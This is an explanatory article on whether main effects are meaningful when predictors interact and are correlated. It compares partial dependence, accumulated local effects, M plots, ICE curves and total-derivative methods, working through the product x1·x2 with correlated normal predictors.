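# Are main effects meaningful when predictors interact strongly and depend on each other?

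## What are main effects, interactions and dependent predictors?

In statistics and machine learning, a main effect is a function of one input variable that summarises what the variable contributes to a model's output. It is usually drawn as a curve, with the variable on the horizontal axis and its contribution on the vertical axis. In a simple model, the curve is one term of the formula. Inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another, and they are statistically dependent when knowing one gives information about another. When inputs both interact and are dependent, statisticians have several seemingly reasonable definitions of the main effect, which give different curves for the same model.

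### Why people want one curve per predictor

An analyst has records of many cases, each with a response (say, the number of bicycles rented in an hour) and the values of several predictors (the hour, the temperature, the wind speed). A learning algorithm uses these records to fit a model, which is a function f(x) = f(x1, x2, …, xd) that predicts the response from the d predictors. If the model is a linear regression, f is a short formula and the effect of x1 is the coefficient of x1. If it is a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, f may have thousands of parameters, none of which belongs to x1 alone, so the analyst can learn the effect of x1 only by evaluating f at many points.

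Some people want to know a predictor's effect because their goal is explanation, as when researchers search medical records for new risk factors for a disease. But Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, argue that effects matter even when prediction is the only goal. If a model's predicted risk of a cardiac event falls as patients age, either the model is unreliable or the relationship is a surprising discovery. Regulators may also want evidence that a credit-risk model does not penalise applicants for their age or race. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, say that opaque models cause the most trouble in healthcare, law and finance.

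A single number per predictor would be simpler than a curve, but it loses the shape of the effect. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which describes a system for interpreting models of nucleotide sequences, gives examples of shapes that would be lost: thresholds, where the effect jumps at one value of a predictor, and effects that favour one class at low values and the other class at high values. No single coefficient can express the second kind. Plotting f against x1 for many settings of the other predictors keeps more information than one curve, but Apley and Zhu regard such bundles of curves as closer to plots of interactions, and write that for a main effect one wants "a single aggregated curve".

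### Additive functions

For one class of functions there is no doubt about what the curve should be. An additive function is a constant plus one function of each predictor:

f(x) = β0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fd(xd)

If f = x1 + x2², then raising x1 from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output whatever the value of x2, so the main effect of x1 is a straight line. Likewise, the main effect of x2 is a parabola. Only the height of each curve is arbitrary. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) point out in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that adding a constant Δ to f1 and subtracting it from f2 leaves f unchanged. Analysts usually fix the heights by shifting each curve so that it averages zero over the data and adding the difference to β0. A function may also be additive in x1 alone, meaning that it equals f1(x1) plus any function of the other predictors. The main effect of x1 is then still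 f1, up to a constant.

The same property can be stated in terms of slopes. The local effect of x1 at a point is the partial derivative ∂f/∂x1, the rate at which the output changes when x1 changes slightly and the other predictors stay fixed. Decision trees have jumps instead of slopes, so for them the local effect is a finite difference, f at the right end of a short interval of x1 minus f at the left end. When f is additive in x1, the local effect of x1 depends only on x1. Zhu and Apley (2025) illustrate this in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* with f = x1 + x2 and thirty simulated cases. Within each interval of x1, every case has the same local effect.

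### Interactions

An interaction is what breaks this. In the definition that Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, give, x1 and x2 interact if the change in f that results from changing x1 depends on the value of x2. For numerical predictors this amounts to a condition on the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x1∂x2: its square must have a positive average over the distribution of the predictors. Without derivatives, one can compare four points. Move x1 from a to b while x2 equals c, do it again while x2 equals d, and subtract one change from the other:

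[f(b, d) − f(a, d)] − [f(b, c) − f(a, c)]

An additive function gives zero for every choice of a, b, c and d.

Apley and Zhu fitted a neural network to two years of hourly bicycle rental counts in Washington, DC. In that network, weather and hour of the day interact: worse weather lowers rentals at every hour, but much more at rush hour. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, found another interaction in bike-sharing data. The hour has a different effect on working days than on other days, but the overall curve for the hour does not show this difference.

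Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAILS* that, at a fixed value of a predictor, any variation in its local effect must come from interactions. In their example function, x1³ + x2 + 0.5·x1·x2, the local effect of x1 is 3x1² + 0.5x2. This effect varies along x1 because x1³ is curved, which is not an interaction. When x1 is fixed, only 0.5x2 still varies, which comes from the product term.

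The simplest interaction is the product, f = x1·x2. The local effect of x1 is x2, so it is positive for some cases and negative for others. The mixed derivative is 1 everywhere.

### Splitting a function into parts

It is natural to hope that one could take any function, interactions and all, and pull out the piece that belongs to x1. A functional decomposition attempts this by writing f as a constant, plus main effects, plus interactions between pairs, and so on up to a term that involves every predictor:

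f(x) = g0 + Σ gj(xj) + Σ gjk(xj, xk) + … + g12…d(x)

Such a decomposition always exists, because the last term can absorb whatever the others leave over. The trouble is that there are endlessly many. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, put it as a problem of identification: effects can move between the main effects and the interactions while every prediction stays the same. For the product, a line of school algebra is enough to see it:

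x1·x2 = (x1 − a)(x2 − b) + b·x1 + a·x2 − a·b

This is true for any numbers a and b. If both are zero, there are no main effects. If b = 3, the main effect of x1 is a line with slope 3. The main effect doesn't have to be a line, because we can add any function h(x1) to it and subtract the same function from the interaction. The mixed derivative of the interaction term is 1 in every case. So whether there is an interaction depends only on f, but the main effects also depend on how we split f into terms. Statisticians must add a rule to make that split unique.

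### Averaging, and what to average over

Most rules involve some kind of average. If x1 and x2 interact, the plot of f against x1 has a different shape for each value of x2, and the analyst has to combine these shapes to get one curve. Zhu and Apley write that understanding the effect of a predictor requires "some form of averaging" across the values of the others.

Averaging over an interaction can hide a predictor's effect even when the predictors are independent. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) simulated a response in which the slope of x2 is +6 when a third predictor is at least zero and −6 when it is negative, each of which happens half the time. They fitted a random forest and averaged its predictions, and the resulting curve for x2 was almost flat. The curve is correct as an average, but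 it describes none of the cases, since the slope in each is either +6 or −6.

Two predictors are dependent if knowing the value of one changes the distribution of the other. Correlation is the best-known form of dependence but not the only one, and Molnar and colleagues warn against treating a correlation near zero as proof of independence. For instance, if x1 is distributed symmetrically around zero and x2 equals x1², their correlation is zero although x1 determines x2 completely. If predictors are jointly normal, however, zero correlation does imply independence. Zhu and Apley consider correlation the norm in large observational data sets. In the bicycle data, for example, the air temperature, the "feels like" temperature and the month all vary together.

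When predictors depend on each other, some combinations of values have no data. The grid below is a coarse scatter plot of two standard normal predictors with correlation 0.9. Each cell shows the expected number of cases out of 1,000, rounded.

| | x1 below −1 | x1 from −1 to 0 | x1 from 0 to 1 | x1 above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x2 above 1** | 0 | 1 | 42 | 115 |
| **x2 from 0 to 1** | 1 | 70 | 228 | 42 |
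| **x2 from −1 to 0** | 42 | 228 | 70 | 1 |
| **x2 below −1** | 115 | 42 | 1 | 0 |

The cases lie along the diagonal, and the upper-left and lower-right corners are empty. If the predictors were independent, each of the four corners would hold about 25 cases. Zhu and Apley plot a sample of 100 points from the same distribution, then shuffle the x1 values among the cases, which moves many of the points into the empty corners.

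A fitted model still returns predictions for those corners, but they are extrapolations and may have little to do with the data. For example, x1·x2 and the additive function ½(x1² + x2²) differ by ½(x1 − x2)², which averages only 0.1 over the distribution in the grid, while the product has a standard deviation of about 1.35. Yet at x1 = −2, x2 = 2, the product is −4 and the additive function is +4. Cases near the diagonal therefore give a learning algorithm little basis for choosing between a pure interaction and a function with no interaction. Friedman and Popescu also warn that when predictors are highly correlated, even an accurate model can contain substantial interactions that are absent from the true relationship.

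Suppose now that f is exactly x1·x2 and the analyst wants the height or slope of the curve for x1 at x1 = 2. The analyst could average over all values of x2, in the proportions in which they occur overall, in which case half of them are negative. Alternatively, the analyst could average over only the values that occur together with x1 = 2. In the grid's distribution, those are normal with mean 1.8 and standard deviation 0.44, and only about two in 100,000 are negative. When the predictors are independent, both options use the same distribution of x2. When the function is additive, the choice doesn't change an average of local effects, because the local effect of x1 is the same at every x2. The choice therefore affects that average only when the predictors both depend on each other and interact.

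*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) adds a third option, holding the other predictors at one fixed baseline instead of averaging, and derives a separate decomposition from each of the three. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) similarly argues that the decomposition of a model that predicts survival times is unique only once one chooses a reference distribution, and that different distributions lead to different interpretations.

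### The product of two correlated predictors

Apley and Zhu combine interaction and dependence in one small example. The function is f(x1, x2) = x1·x2. The predictors X1 and X2 are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Given that X1 equals x1, X2 is normal with mean ρ·x1 and variance 1 − ρ². Because the formula and the distribution are both exact, a disagreement about the main effect can't come from a badly fitted model or a small sample.

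Partial dependence (PD) averages the model's output over the other predictor's own distribution and gives x1 a main effect of zero. Accumulated local effects (ALE) averages the local effects of x1 over cases near each value of x1, then sums these averages along the range of x1. This gives x1 a main effect of ½ρ(x1² − 1), which is a parabola.

At ρ = 0.9 the parabola rises from −0.45 in the middle to 1.35 at x1 = 2 and x1 = −2, so the methods give considerably different answers. They differ only when the predictors both interact and depend on each other. At ρ = 0 the parabola flattens to zero and the methods agree, and for an additive function they agree at any ρ. Apley and Zhu, who introduced ALE, left open whether main effects are "even meaningful" when predictors both interact strongly and depend on each other.

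## Why do partial dependence and accumulated local effects disagree?

PD and ALE give different curves for x1·x2 because they average over different values of x2. The formulas below show this exactly. They also cover the M plot, an older method that uses the same x2 values as ALE but gives a curve that differs from both PD and ALE.

### ICE curves and partial dependence

Suppose an analyst takes one case from the data, keeps its x2 fixed and varies x1. The model's output then traces a curve. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, call it an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. For case i, the formula is

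ICE⁽ⁱ⁾(x1) = f(x1, x2⁽ⁱ⁾)

where x2⁽ⁱ⁾ is the value of x2 in case i. In a model with more predictors, x2 stands here and below for all the predictors other than x1. The curve shows what the model would predict for that case if x1 were different and everything else stayed the same. For f = x1·x2 it is a straight line through the origin with slope x2⁽ⁱ⁾, so a case with x2 = 1.5 has a rising line and a case with x2 = −1.5 has a falling one.

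The PD curve is the average of the ICE curves. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, defined it as

PD(x1) = E[f(x1, X2)]

Here E means the average, and the capital letter marks X2 as a random quantity, drawn from its own distribution regardless of x1. To find the height of the curve at x1 = 2, the analyst sets x1 to 2 in every record, leaves the other predictors unchanged, runs the model on the altered records and averages the predictions.

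Friedman recommended PD as a summary for models in which the shape of the individual curves does not depend too strongly on the other predictors. Goldstein and colleagues proposed plotting the individual (ICE) curves because the average can hide differences among them. In their random forest model of Boston house prices, the PD curve for the age of the homes was nearly flat, although some ICE curves rose with age and others fell.

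### The M plot

The M plot also averages the output, but only over cases that really have the given value of x1:

M(x1) = E[f(X1, X2) | X1 = x1]

The vertical bar means "among cases where". In practice few cases have exactly x1 = 2, so the analyst averages the predictions for cases with x1 close to 2. The model therefore only has to predict for combinations of predictor values that occur.

Cases with a high x1 also differ from other cases in x2, and the M plot for x1 combines the effects of both differences. For example, in the additive function x1 + x2², the effect of x1 is a straight line, but its M plot is x1 + E[X2² | X1 = x1]. If the predictors are standard normal with correlation ρ, this equals x1 + ρ²x1² plus a constant, and the squared term comes entirely from x2. Apley and Zhu compare this with omitted variable bias in regression, where leaving out a relevant predictor distorts the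 coefficient of any predictor correlated with it. They fitted a regression tree to 200 cases of x1 + x2², with the two predictors scattered closely around the line x2 = x1. The M plots for x1 and x2 were nearly the same, although the true effect of x1 is linear and that of x2 is quadratic.

Friedman rejected the M plot for this reason in 2001. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, knows of no scientific recommendation for it and includes it only as an example of an unsuitable tool. That judgement is about showing a predictor's effect. For estimating the model's output when only x1 is known, the M plot is the right curve, and PD and ALE can mislead. In an example from Bodensteiner's *Comparison of ALE and PDP*, f = x1 + x2 − x3, where x3 equals x2 on average. PD and ALE both give x2 a line with slope 1, but cases with a higher x2 do not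 have a higher output on average, because their x3 is also higher on average and cancels the gain.

### Accumulated local effects

ALE keeps the M plot's restriction to cases that occur, but averages slopes instead of outputs:

ALE(x1) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x1 | X1 = z] dz − constant, with z running from z0 to x1

The expectation is the average local effect among cases where X1 equals z, and the integral adds up these averages from z0, at the lower end of the data, to x1. The constant shifts the curve so that its average over the data is zero, which makes the exact choice of z0 irrelevant. For the function x1 + x2², the slope in x1 is 1 for every case, so x2² drops out and ALE gives the correct straight line.

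PD has a formula of the same kind. Since the slope of an average is the average of the slopes, the PD curve rises at x1 = z by the mean of ∂f/∂x1 over all values of X2. Therefore

PD(x1) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x1(z, X2)] dz + constant, again from z0 to x1

So PD accumulates local effects as well. The two formulas differ only in the condition X1 = z, which determines how much weight each value of x2 gets. (The constants affect only the height.)

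The M plot and ALE give the same weights to the values of x2, but the M plot averages outputs and ALE averages slopes. As x1 increases, the M plot averages over different cases, with different values of x2. Its slope is therefore the ALE slope plus the effect of that change in x2 on the average output. PD uses the same values of x2 at every x1, so averaging outputs and averaging slopes lead to the same PD curve.

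### How to compute an ALE curve

Nobody needs to know the distribution of the predictors to estimate ALE. Apley and Zhu's estimator replaces the derivative with a difference, the conditional average with an average over a bin, and the integral with a sum:

1. Divide the range of x1 into K bins. Apley and Zhu place the edges at quantiles, so that each bin holds about the same number of cases.
2. For each case in a bin, run the model twice, with x1 moved to the right edge of the bin and then to the left edge. Keep the case's other predictors unchanged and subtract the second prediction from the first.
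3. Average these paired differences within the bin.
4. Add the averages from the leftmost bin up to the bin that contains x1.
5. Subtract the mean height over all cases, so that the curve averages zero.

If zₖ is the right edge of bin k and nₖ the number of cases in it, steps 2 and 3 give bin k the value

(1/nₖ) Σ [f(zₖ, x2⁽ⁱ⁾) − f(zₖ₋₁, x2⁽ⁱ⁾)]

where the sum runs over the cases i in the bin.

Suppose f = x1·x2 and the bin from x1 = 0.9 to x1 = 1.1 holds three cases, with x2 values of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1. For the first case, the model returns 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77 at the right edge and 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 at the left edge, a difference of 0.14. The differences for the other two cases are 0.18 and 0.22. The mean difference is 0.18, so the ALE curve rises by 0.18 across this bin.

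PD also changes x1 from 0.9 to 1.1, but for every case in the data. Each prediction changes by 0.2 times the case's x2, so the mean change is 0.2 times the overall mean of x2. That mean is about 0, so the PD curve stays level. PD and ALE use the same model and the same step in x1, and differ here only in the x2 values they average over.

Step 2 takes the difference between two predictions with the same x2, so anything x2 adds to both cancels. In x1 + x2², for instance, the x2² terms cancel and the difference is the width of the bin. Apley and Zhu compare this to experiments that use paired measurements to block out a nuisance factor.

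The procedure also works for models without derivatives, such as decision trees. In the August 2019 version of their paper, Apley and Zhu define ALE as the limit of the binned calculation as the bins become narrower. If f is smooth, this limit is the integral given earlier. If f jumps at some value of x1, the ALE curve jumps there by the average size of the jump in f.

ALE also takes less computation than PD. It needs two model runs per case however many bins there are, while PD needs one run per case for every point on the curve. With 50 points, PD takes 25 times as many runs. For surfaces that show the joint effect of two predictors on a 50 by 50 grid, it takes 625 times as many. On Apley and Zhu's laptop, each PD surface for the bicycle model took about eight minutes on a 100 by 100 grid, and each ALE surface took less than a second.

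However, the choice of bins can hide features of the model. Bodensteiner fitted a random forest to Munich rents, using floor space and number of rooms. The forest predicted a sudden drop in rent among the largest flats, which appeared in the PD curve and in nearly all the ICE curves. But there were so few large flats that the quantile rule put all those of 109 square metres or more into one bin. The ALE curve was therefore a straight line over that range and did not show the drop. It looked more like the real housing market but described the model less accurately.

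### The three curves for x1·x2

To derive all three curves, recall that X2 has mean 0 overall and mean ρ·x1 among cases with X1 = x1.

For PD, x1 is a fixed number and comes out of the average:

PD(x1) = E[x1·X2] = x1·E[X2] = 0

For the M plot, the average of X2 is the conditional one:

M(x1) = x1·E[X2 | X1 = x1] = ρx1²

Since X1² has mean 1, this curve has mean ρ, and centring it gives ρ(x1² − 1).

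For ALE, the local effect is ∂f/∂x1 = x2, and its average among cases with X1 = z is ρz. Accumulating gives

∫ ρz dz = ½ρ(x1² − z0²), from z0 to x1

The mean of this over the data is ½ρ(1 − z0²). Subtracting it removes z0 and leaves

ALE(x1) = ½ρ(x1² − 1)

The 2016 version of Apley and Zhu's paper printed the coefficient as ρ instead of ½ρ, which the 2019 version corrects.

| Method | Main effect of x1, centred | Value at x1 = 2, ρ = 0.9 |
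|---|---|---|
| PD | 0 | 0 |
| ALE | ½ρ(x1² − 1) | 1.35 |
| M plot | ρ(x1² − 1) | 2.7 |

The formula gives ½ × 0.9 × (1.1² − 0.9²) = 0.18, which matches the bin worked by hand. Over the same interval the M plot rises by 0.36. Half of this rise comes from increasing x1 with x2 held fixed, which is what ALE measures. The other half comes from the increase in the typical x2, from 0.81 among cases with x1 = 0.9 to 0.99 among cases with x1 = 1.1. The halves are equal because x1 and x2 enter the product symmetrically, so the M plot is exactly twice the ALE curve.

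With its zero means, the running example is an extreme case. Grömping derives the curves for a linear model with both main-effect terms and a product term,

f = β0 + β1x1 + β2x2 + β3x1x2

where the predictors are normal with any means and variances. In her numerical example, f = 200 + x1 − 0.5x2 + 0.1x1x2. The predictor x1 has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and x2 has mean 50 and standard deviation 5. She plots the effect of x2. Its PD curve is a line with slope −0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 0.5, whatever the correlation. At correlation 0.9, the ALE curve is −1.3x2 + 0.018x2² plus a constant. Its slope is also 0.5 at x2 = 50, but 0.14 at x2 = 40 and 0.86 at x2 = 60. At correlation −0.9 it bends the other way, with the steeper part on the left.

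In this model, both curves show that predictions rise with x2, but they differ in whether the rise gets faster. The M plot is much further off. Its slope at x2 = 50 is 2.66, of which 2.16 comes from x1 changing along with x2.

### What is left for the interaction

A main effect is one term of a decomposition, so whatever a method leaves out of the main effects must go into the interaction. With only two predictors, the PD surface for the pair is f itself, because there is no other predictor to average over. Both PD main effects are zero, and so is the PD constant, which is the average of the product when X1 and X2 are drawn independently. The PD interaction is therefore x1·x2.

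ALE builds its second-order effect from the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x1∂x2, which is 1 everywhere for the product. If a and b are the lower ends of the ranges of x1 and x2, accumulating this derivative along both axes gives

(x1 − a)(x2 − b) = x1·x2 − b·x1 − a·x2 + a·b

This surface still contains main effects in the ALE sense, which Apley and Zhu subtract. Its slope in x1 is x2 − b, with average ρz − b among cases where X1 = z, so its ALE main effect for x1 is ½ρx1² − b·x1 plus a constant. In the same way, the one for x2 is ½ρx2² − a·x2 plus a constant. After subtracting both, all terms with a or b as a coefficient cancel except for constants, and we have

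x1·x2 − ½ρ(x1² + x2²) + constant

X1·X2 and ½ρ(X1² + X2²) both have average ρ, so the expression without the constant averages zero, and centring sets the constant to zero. No main effect remains, because the slope in x1 is now x2 − ρx1, and its average among cases with X1 = x1 is ρx1 − ρx1 = 0.

Adding up all the ALE terms, starting with the mean output ρ, must give back the function:

ρ + ½ρ(x1² − 1) + ½ρ(x2² − 1) + x1·x2 − ½ρ(x1² + x2²) = x1·x2

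The squares and constants cancel when the ALE terms are added. For example, at x1 = x2 = 2 with ρ = 0.9, the ALE terms are 0.9 for the mean, 1.35 for each main effect and 0.4 for the interaction, which sum to 4. The PD terms also sum to 4, but the interaction is 4 and the other terms are zero.

The two methods thus give the same total but divide it differently between main effects and interactions. Bodensteiner saw this in plots for the function x1·x2·x3, with x2 and x3 strongly correlated. The PD and ALE main-effect curves had different shapes, but when he added the ALE main effects of x1 and x2 to their second-order effect, the resulting surface looked much the same as the PD surface.

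### Where the methods agree

If X1 and X2 are independent, the PD and ALE integrals are identical for every function f, even one with strong interactions. In Grömping's example, both curves for x2 have slope 0.5 when the correlation is zero.

If f is additive, the local effect of x1 does not vary with x2. PD and ALE therefore both return the true f1, up to a constant, however strongly the predictors depend on each other. Apley and Zhu call this property additive recovery. Goldstein and colleagues describe the same situation using ICE curves, which all have the same shape when the model is additive and differ only in height.

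Additive recovery extends to interactions. If f has pairwise interactions but none of higher order, the second-order ALE effect of each pair equals the true interaction, give or take functions of one predictor. PD has a similar property. This is why x1·x2 and x1·x2 − ½ρ(x1² + x2²) both count as correct, since they differ only by a function of x1 and a function of x2. Apley and Zhu add, in the slides *Visualizing the effects of predictor variables in blackbox supervised learning models*, that ALE recovers the main effect of x1 as long as x1 takes part in no interaction, even if other predictors interact with one another.

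Independence and additivity each guarantee that PD and ALE agree, but the curves can also coincide without either. Bodensteiner's example with x1·x2·x3 contains such a case. There x1 interacts with x3 and changes its spread but not its average, so the two are dependent. The local effect of x1 is x2·x3, and its average is the same at every value of x1, so in theory PD and ALE give x1 the same straight line. Because x3 moves with x2, PD gives x2 a line but ALE gives it roughly a parabola. The methods disagree when a predictor's average local effect, taken among cases with a given value of that predictor, changes with that value because the distribution of the other predictors changes.

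Parallel PD and ALE curves suggest but do not prove that a model is additive. The textbook chapter *Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles* plots the effect of floor area in a random forest for apartment prices. The PD and ALE curves are parallel, and the M plot is steeper because larger apartments also have more rooms. The chapter takes the parallel curves as a sign that the model is additive in these predictors, but an interaction whose average did not change with floor area would also produce parallel curves.

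### Products and multiplicative recovery

For products, PD has a property that ALE lacks. Suppose f = g(x1)·h(x2). Then

PD(x1) = g(x1)·E[h(X2)]

The average of h(X2) is the same at every x1, so the PD curve has the shape of g, scaled by that average, whether or not the predictors are dependent. For ALE, the average slope at z is g′(z)·E[h(X2) | X1 = z]. The second factor is constant when the predictors are independent, so ALE also returns the shape of g. Dependence usually makes that factor vary with z, which scales the slope of g by different amounts along the curve and changes its shape.

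Friedman regarded this as a reason to trust PD. In a product, each case's ICE curve is a multiple of g, so he held that the average of these curves completely describes how the output varies with x1. This argument fails when the average multiplier is zero, as in the running example, where g(x1) = x1 and the average multiplier is the mean of X2. The PD curve is then flat, and the shape of g cannot be read from it. If X2 had mean 3 instead, PD would give 3x1 and ALE would give 3x1 + ½ρ(x1² − 1). PD therefore depends on the mean of X2, and measuring x2 from a different zero makes x1·x2 a different function.

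*Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles* works through a similar case, f = (x1 + 1)·x2, where x1 and x2 are always equal and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The PD for x1 is again zero, because x2 has mean zero. The M plot for x1 is x1² + x1, and its ALE is ½x1² plus a constant. The chapter calls the PD estimate correct but misleading, because x1 clearly has an effect. The M plot combines the effects of both predictors. The ALE main effect of x2 is ½x2² + x2 plus a constant, and since the predictors are equal, the two ALE curves add up to the M plot, apart from a constant.

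Apley and Zhu acknowledge that PD has the stronger recovery property, but question whether that property is desirable. They think it probably is when the factors are independent, but find this "unclear" when the factors are dependent, and give x1·x2 as an example.

### Apley and Zhu's verdict

They do not favor either method in this example, although they introduced ALE and recommend it as a standard tool for other reasons. They say the interaction is so strong that one must look at the second-order effects to understand the function, and that both methods recover these effects correctly. For the main effects, they say it is unclear whether zero is any more or less meaningful than the parabola.

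They then consider the case for each curve. A main effect of zero would probably be the natural answer for independent predictors, but ALE gives zero there too, so this does not favour PD. When ρ is large and positive, the local effect x2 is mostly positive where x1 is positive and mostly negative where x1 is negative, as it would be for a quadratic function. For this reason, they write, "one might argue" that the parabola is more revealing. They add that the debate is "largely academic", because nobody should interpret lower-order effects "in a vacuum" when strong interactions are present.

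Partial dependence (PD) and accumulated local effects (ALE) describe the same function, and each reproduces it exactly when all its terms are added together. An analyst who reads the main effects together with the interaction therefore loses nothing by choosing either. Apley and Zhu write in their slides that PD, ALE and the functional ANOVA decompositions all try to estimate "the same thing (sort of)", and that the methods differ in how they subtract the lower-order functions.

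But the verdict assumes that analysts look at the interactions, which is easy with two predictors. The bicycle model has 11 predictors and therefore 55 pairs, and most people will look at the 11 curves first. Grömping defends studying main effects by arguing that plots of them are usually the first step of an analysis, so they must give sensible results even when there are interactions. An analyst who takes only that first step with x1·x2 will conclude either that x1 has no effect or that its effect is a parabola, depending on which of the two methods the software uses.

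## What do local derivatives reveal about a predictor's effect?

For f = x1·x2, the local effect of x1 is x2, which usually has the same sign as x1 when their correlation ρ is strong and positive. Apley and Zhu give this as a reason to find the parabola more revealing than a flat line, though the strength of that reason depends on ρ.

### How many cases follow the curve

Among cases with X1 = x1, the local effect is normal with mean ρx1 and variance 1 − ρ². The share of these cases with a positive local effect is therefore

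Φ(ρx1 / √(1 − ρ²))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

| Value of x1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 65% | 85% |
| 1 | 62% | 77% | 98% |
| 2 | 74% | 93% | over 99.9% |

At x1 = 1, the ALE curve slopes upward for both ρ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.3. As x1 increases from there, the output rises for about 98% of cases when ρ = 0.9, but falls for 38% of cases when ρ = 0.3. Across all values of x1, the sign of the local effect matches the sign of the curve's slope in 86% of cases at ρ = 0.9 and 60% at ρ = 0.3, compared with 50% for guessing.

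The two ALE curves, 0.45(x1² − 1) and 0.15(x1² − 1), have the same shape, so their plots look identical if the software scales each vertical axis to fit its curve. But the curve summarizes the local effects well in the first model and poorly in the second.

The missing information is the spread of the local effects. Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues (2023), in *RHALE*, define it at each value z of the predictor as the standard deviation σ(z), where

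σ²(z) = E[(∂f/∂x1 − μ(z))² | X1 = z]

and μ(z) is the average local effect among the same cases, which is the slope of the ALE curve. For the product, σ(z) is √(1 − ρ²) at every z, or 0.44 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.95 at ρ = 0.3. At x1 = 1, the average local effect is about twice the spread in the first model and less than a third of it in the second. The Munich Center for Machine Learning, in MCML (2026), describes the ALE curve as a summary of the typical effect and a large spread as a sign of interactions or subgroups. With ρ = 0.3, "typical" is too strong a word for an average that has the wrong sign for more than a third of the cases.

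The spread can also matter more in one part of a curve than in another. One function that Gkolemis and colleagues use contains the product x1·x2, with x2 independent of x1, and a sine wave that affects the output only where x1 is negative. For x1 between −0.5 and −0.4, the local effects average about 6 with a standard deviation of 2, so nearly all are positive. Where x1 is positive, they average 0 with the same standard deviation. The ALE curve is flat there, but changing x1 still changes the output in almost every case. Likewise, the parabola's slope is zero at x1 = 0, although half of the cases have a positive local effect there and half have a negative one.

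Wide bins exaggerate the spread of local effects. Suppose ρ = 0.9 and one bin covers x1 from 0 to 2. The average local effect rises from 0 to 1.8 across the bin, so the pooled spread includes this change as well as the differences among cases with the same x1. Gkolemis and colleagues prove that the pooled variance is the true variance plus the mean squared deviation of the average local effect, μ(z), from its average over the bin. If the cases are spread evenly over the bin, the pooled variance is 0.19 + 0.27 = 0.46, which gives a standard deviation of 0.68 instead of 0.44.

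Derivatives also miss jumps. In another example from *RHALE*, the function is 0.2x1 − 5x2, plus 10x2 whenever x3 is positive, and all three predictors are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The local effect of x2 is −5 or +5. Its average is 0, but its standard deviation of 5 shows that x2 does affect the output. The derivative with respect to x3 is zero wherever it exists. Gkolemis and colleagues count the last term as part of the effect of x2, and take the zero average and zero spread for x3 as confirmation that x3 is unrelated to the output. But when x3 rises past zero, the output changes by 10x2, which ranges from −10 to +10. A finite difference across the jump would detect this change. A zero spread of derivatives therefore rules out interactions only if the function has no jumps.

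### Where the factor ½ comes from

If ρ is close to 1, x2 is close to x1 and the output is close to x1², which has slope 2x1. The ALE curve is close to ½x1² plus a constant, which has slope x1. The chain rule accounts for the difference. Along the line x2 = x1, both predictors change together, so

d(x1·x2)/dx1 = x2 + x1·(dx2/dx1) = x1 + x1

The first term is the local effect of x1, and the second is the local effect of x2 multiplied by the rate at which x2 changes with x1. The ALE curve for x1 includes only the first term. The curve for x2 accounts for the other half, and on the line x2 = x1 the two curves add up to x1², apart from a constant.

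The shares are equal because both predictors have the same exponent. For x1²·x2, the output along the line is x1³, with slope 3x1². The derivative with respect to x1 contributes 2x1² of that slope and the derivative with respect to x2 contributes x1², so the shares are two thirds and one third.

Bodensteiner uses the same approximation to explain the curved ALE plots for x1·x2·x3, where x3 is close to x2 and x2·x3 therefore behaves like a square. To check this, he replaced the function with x1·x2². ALE again gave x2 a quadratic curve, and this time PD did too. However, the two ALE curves differ in height. In his example x1 averages 0.25, so in theory the curve for x2 is x2²/4 with the new function and x2²/8 with the original, plus constants, because ALE assigns the other half of the original function's quadratic effect to x3.

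The functions x1², x1·x2 and ½(x1² + x2²) also return the same values wherever x2 = x1. At correlations close to 1, ALE gives x1 an effect of x1² for the first function and ½x1² for the other two. A partial derivative measures how a function changes when one predictor moves off the line x2 = x1 while the other stays fixed, and the three functions differ only off that line.

### Total derivatives

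Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Model Interpretation*, turn the chain rule into a method. They assume that each of the other predictors equals a function of x1 plus noise that is independent of x1. With two predictors, this means X2 = m(X1) + noise, and the total derivative of f with respect to x1 is

∂f/∂x1 + (∂f/∂x2)·m′(x1)

Averaging this over cases with a given x1 and accumulating the averages gives what they call the accumulated total derivative effect. Its first part is the ALE curve. The second part, which they call the accumulated cross effect, is the effect of x1 through its relation to x2. They prove that the total equals the M plot, up to a constant.

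In the running example, m(x1) = ρx1. The ALE curve and the cross effect both have average slope ρz at x1 = z, so each accumulates to ½ρx1² and the total is ρx1². If X2 had mean 3 instead of 0, the ALE curve would gain the term 3x1 and the cross effect would stay the same, so only the quadratic term would be split equally between them.

The proof depends on the assumption about the noise, which jointly normal predictors satisfy. The proof fails if x1 affects the spread of x2 but not its average. For example, suppose X2 is X1 times independent standard normal noise and f = x2². The M plot for x1 is then x1², but both parts of the total derivative are zero because f doesn't depend directly on x1 and m is constant.

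The total derivative describes how the output changes as a predictor changes and the other predictors change with it as they usually do, so it can be large for a predictor that the function does not contain. Liu and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases of x1² + x2 plus noise and trained a neural network on them, with a third predictor, x3, that was nearly equal to −x1. The ALE curve for x3 was flat, as it should be, but its total effect was strong and similar in shape to those of x1 and x2.

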